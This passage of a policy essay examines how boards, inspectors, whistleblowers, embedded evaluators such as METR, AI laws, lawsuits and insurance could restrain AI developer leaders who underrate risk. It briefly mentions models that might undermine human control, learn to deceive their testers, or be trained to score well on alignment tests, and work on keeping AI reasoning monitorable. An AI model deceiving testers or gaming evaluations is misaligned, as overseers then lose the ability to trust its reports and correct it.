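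Defenders of boards and trusts can reply that the power to dismiss a chief executive may work even if it is never used. Suppose that launching a model early is worth $100 million to a chief executive in pay and prestige, and that losing the job would cost them $2 billion. The chief executive should wait if the chance of being dismissed for an early launch is above 5%. A board that would dismiss the chief executive in one such case out of 15, or about 7%, could therefore prevent every early launch without dismissing anyone.

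The threat of punishment after an accident has the least effect on overconfident leaders, who most need restraining. Suppose the board would act only if the model did serious damage, and the true chance of this is 10%. A realistic chief executive expects to lose $200 million on average by launching early, and waits. An overconfident one who puts the chance at 1% expects to lose only $20 million, and launches. A committee that can stop a launch because of a test result doesn't have this weakness, because its power doesn't depend on what the leader expects to happen.

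Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, found that overconfident executives were more likely to be sued by shareholders, and that they seemed to behave more cautiously after being sued. An actual lawsuit evidently restrained them when the general threat of one had not. Stronger boards also helped, since the extra risk of lawsuits shrank after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms.

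Boards also seem more willing to act when a failure is public and hard to dispute. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Changed Firms’ Responses to Announcements of Earnings Restatements* (2021), companies that had to correct their published accounts became much more likely to replace their chief executives after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. By then, chief executives had to certify the accounts personally. Requiring the head of an AI developer to sign its risk reports might have a similar effect, although a wrong profit figure is much easier to prove than a wrong judgement about a model.

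Boards and trusts will face a harder test when caution is expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors find out whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, made much the same point about public benefit in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Neither the Trust nor OpenAI's committee has publicly had to choose between caution and revenue.

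If these bodies do deter leaders, the companies should have internal evidence of it, such as launches that staff postponed because they expected the committee to refuse, or safeguards they added after a trustee's question. The committee and the Trust could publish the number of such cases each year without revealing anything about the models. Until they do, outsiders could reasonably apply the Boeing judge's reasoning and assume that unrecorded oversight did not take place.

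## Can staff, regulators and outside evaluators restrain a leader?

A government inspector can enter a factory without the chief executive's permission and won't be fired for displeasing them. Few directors or trustees are that independent. Economists have measured how much inspectors reduce injuries in ordinary workplaces. Their results and aviation's long experience with confidential reporting give some idea of which outside checks could work on an AI developer whose leader sees little danger.

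### Random inspections

Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had a bad year, and many of those workplaces would have improved anyway. California avoided much of this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but weren't inspected. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspected companies lost sales, cut jobs or closed more often.

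The comparison was only partly randomized, because Levine and colleagues didn't have the list from which California drew the names. They chose the uninspected companies themselves, matching them by industry and region. The Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the causal evidence as only moderate.

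The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that assigned some inspections at random. The programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average US injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supports policy research. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Similar estimates from two different programmes make it fairly likely that the effect is real, though both concern everyday injuries rather than explosions.

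No US inspector has a general right to test an AI developer's unreleased models, and one who had it would have few rules to enforce. By contrast, an inspector who finds an unguarded saw can point to the rule it breaks, order the company to fit a guard, and fine it if it refuses. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but they may simply have trained their models to do well on those tests.

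### Publicity for violations

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to a fine of more than about $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this threshold as an experiment. A factory with a $41,000 fine got a press release and one with a $39,000 fine did not, although the two were probably about equally dangerous. Johnson then looked at what happened at nearby workplaces in the same industry.

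An OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at other similar workplaces within three miles, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, and to smaller improvements up to 31 miles away. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Customers can punish a company that gets this kind of publicity. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. But Johnson's evidence suggests employers worried mainly about how their own workers would respond. AI developers may be even more exposed to pressure from workers than factories are, because they compete for a small number of researchers who could easily move to a rival. Dario Amodei's account of why recruits choose Anthropic suggests that at least some of them consider a company's reputation for safety.

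AI developers get plenty of bad publicity, but it comes without an official's confirmation that they violated a rule. When a former employee or a journalist accuses a developer of carelessness, the company can dispute the facts, and most readers have no way to tell who is right. California's requirement that developers follow their own safety frameworks could eventually produce confirmed violations to publicise, but only of rules the companies wrote themselves.

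### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an ambiguous approach clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million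 reports.

Nobody knows how many crashes NASA's reporting system for pilots has prevented, since there is no comparable country with heavy airline traffic and no such system. The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because a doubling in reported near misses could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots trust NASA more.

The scheme depends on pilots being able to report a mistake to someone who can't punish them for it. Staff at AI developers mainly fear their employer, which can dismiss them and may control shares worth millions of dollars, so a neutral body like NASA would help only if the law also stopped companies from retaliating. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a report about how a model learned to deceive its testers might reveal how the company trains its models, whereas an airline reveals little by describing a confusing landing approach.

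### The departures of autumn 2026

Without a confidential channel, worried staff at AI developers have mostly complained internally or left. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was one of several. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports.

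On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) sets out both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no details of what they had shared.

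Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that all three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety.

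Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a real confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against people who had annoyed its managers. OpenAI's account is hard to check without knowing how it treated other employees who mishandled similar information and hearing from METR what Korbak told it. The researchers also have an obvious interest in their own version.

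The dismissals may affect OpenAI's remaining staff whichever version is right. Suppose ten employees know about a danger that managers are hiding, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 89%. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 40%. The three researchers wrote that they feared such a chilling effect. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 20 House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until there was independent oversight, a request he was free to ignore.

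### Whom the law protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally and regularly pass the reports on to their directors and officers. The reports could inform a board that would otherwise hear only from the chief executive.

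SB 53's protection is narrow, though. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who happened to notice a problem might not qualify. It also covers disclosures only to certain people, such as the state attorney general, federal authorities and managers with power over the employee or the problem, and outside evaluators are not among them. The law might therefore not protect what Korbak told METR, even if his account is accurate.

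Older California law protects employees more broadly when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government. But building a dangerous model is mostly legal, so an employee with a well-founded fear may have no violation to report. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI employees who report dangers as well as violations.

### Should worried staff leave?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

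There is a good argument for safety researchers to resign if a leader ignores their advice. Their work makes models more reliable and therefore easier to sell, and their presence helps the company recruit others and reassure the public. By staying, they may add more to the company's speed than to its caution. A resignation can also draw attention to a danger in a way that an internal memo can't.

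Leaving also has drawbacks. In the earlier example, if seven of the ten employees resigned before they learned of the danger, the chance that anyone would report it would fall from 89% to 49%. Those who leave also lose access to new information, and because the field moves fast, their knowledge is soon out of date. Their replacements may well be less worried.

Resignations put the most pressure on a company when many people threaten to leave at once, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. Safety staff are a small fraction of a developer's workforce and have usually left one at a time. A group who agreed in advance to resign over a specific decision, such as releasing a model that had failed a test, would have much more influence than if they left separately over a year.

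Earlier departures from OpenAI have had mixed results. Anthropic's founders resigned and built a company with stronger published safety policies, but they also added another competitor. Paul Christiano left in 2021 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation committee that can stop a release. That probably gives him more power over OpenAI's launches than staying on its research team would have. Bengio's advice seems right for people whose managers already ignore them, but much less convincing for someone who can delay a launch or would be among the few to see that something had gone wrong.

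### What METR could see at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to that of its own staff, but another organisation pays the salary. The arrangement aims to give the evaluator an employee's knowledge without making them dependent on the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

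METR's terms have varied between projects. The table draws on METR's own descriptions and, for the October arrangement, on EconoTimes and a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto the review or redact any of it |
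| Assessment of how much AI is speeding up research | Scores of unreleased models, training and staffing data, interviews | Could redact non-public information |
| Risk assessments with employee-like access | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Cannot veto the risk analysis, but can require some redactions |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a fairly light review based only on the Risk Report. Anthropic made no redactions.

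METR spent 11 weeks assessing research speed, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, Bot Mutiny reported. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to Brinsa, the access was better than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself. It did learn when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which was valuable because a model that the public never sees may already be helping to build the next one.

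Although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to say where a redaction affected them. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's fear of helping its rivals is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether each redaction was necessary. In late November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report even to the committee, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

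Anthropic redacted nothing when METR had seen one document, but a great deal when METR had seen much more. Greater access may therefore help evaluators understand the risk better while leaving the public with less of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra thinks this is a serious problem while the methods are so immature, because outside researchers can't improve standards they can't examine. Letting a second evaluator see the same evidence and reach its own conclusion would partly solve this. So would publishing the redacted material a year later, when it would have lost much of its commercial value.

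Evaluators also need to be independent. METR's only compensation for the assessment was free use of Anthropic's models, and it has been willing to criticise the company in public. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. But it is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, which has a business helping companies adopt Anthropic's models and so would have more to lose than METR from a damning report.

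METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. It can only report what it found, which will restrain a leader who cares what staff, investors or governments think of the findings. Amodei says Anthropic adopted the arrangement voluntarily and unilaterally, and he now wants legislation to require it. Without such a law, embedded evaluators will tend to work at companies whose leaders already worry about risk. The companies that signed the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but whether they do still depends on their leaders' willingness to keep the pledge.

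### What the law requires of a leader who sees little risk

Among outside restraints, only statutes and court orders can currently force a developer to act without its leader's consent. Staff can resign, but they can't make the company change course. The table shows the main AI laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Status | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
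| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties on new general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

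Under SB 53, a chief executive who did not believe in catastrophic risk would still have to publish a framework explaining how the company assesses it. The company would also have to release a report with each new frontier model, summarize for the state its assessments of risk from models it uses internally, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the company would set its own thresholds for danger, so a leader who saw little risk could set them very high, follow the framework faithfully and release every model on schedule.

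xAI got an F for governance in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, six months after SB 53 took effect. One grade is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a law that mostly regulates what developers publish.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature and Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed to replace that ban with rules much closer to California's and to create a state office to oversee developers.

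The EU's AI Act does most to limit a leader's discretion. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Most developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both.

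These powers are new, and the Commission has to judge models with the same immature science as everyone else. A developer could also launch a model in the US but not in Europe, or use its most capable model only internally. Models on the European market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

All three laws decide which models to cover partly by the computing power used to train them. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. A developer that found a way to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power could fall below the American threshold.

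### California's suit against OpenAI

Lawsuits can reach conduct that no AI statute covers. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

The suit could restrain OpenAI even before a verdict, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its executives answer questions under oath. Such evidence revealed what the leaders of BP and Massey Energy had known. The state may be able to find out whether OpenAI's staff warned managers that the test environment was insecure. A company that expects such questions has a reason to take warnings seriously, but also to discourage staff from writing them down.

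Court cases are slow, however. Don Blankenship's conviction came more than five years after the explosion at Upper Big Branch, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time. The threat of a future suit, like the threat of dismissal, deters overconfident leaders least. And because shareholders can lose only what they invested, liability alone gives a company too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

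### The argument for compulsory insurance

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance could fix some of these problems. An insurer has to estimate in advance how likely an accident is, and it bases the developer's premium on that estimate rather than the chief executive's.

For example, a leader might believe that there is a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that costs the company $10 billion. If a safeguard halved that risk for $50 million a year, the leader would expect it to save only $5 million a year on average and would refuse to buy it. An insurer that put the chance at 2% would charge at least $200 million a year to cover the whole loss, and could reduce that to $100 million if the company adopted the safeguard. The leader would then save $100 million a year in premiums by spending $50 million on the safeguard, even if they still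 believed the chance was 0.1%.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, because the insurer pays for accidents. Trout therefore thinks it reduces harm only when insurers work hard to prevent losses, for instance by inspecting their customers, refusing to cover reckless ones or paying for safety research. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers set premiums too low in order to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

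Trout proposes a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer that the major developers would own together. A developer could not rely on an insurer it owned alone, because its leader's opinion could then set the price again. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

An insurer would struggle to price an accident that has never happened, and its estimate could be as wrong as the leader's. Nuclear power gives some reason for hope, since US law has required reactor owners to carry liability cover since the 1950s, and the industry now shares a pool of about $16 billion. But that pool would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion disaster. An insurer also couldn't pay any claims after human extinction, so it would have no financial reason to offer a discount for a safeguard that prevented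 only that.
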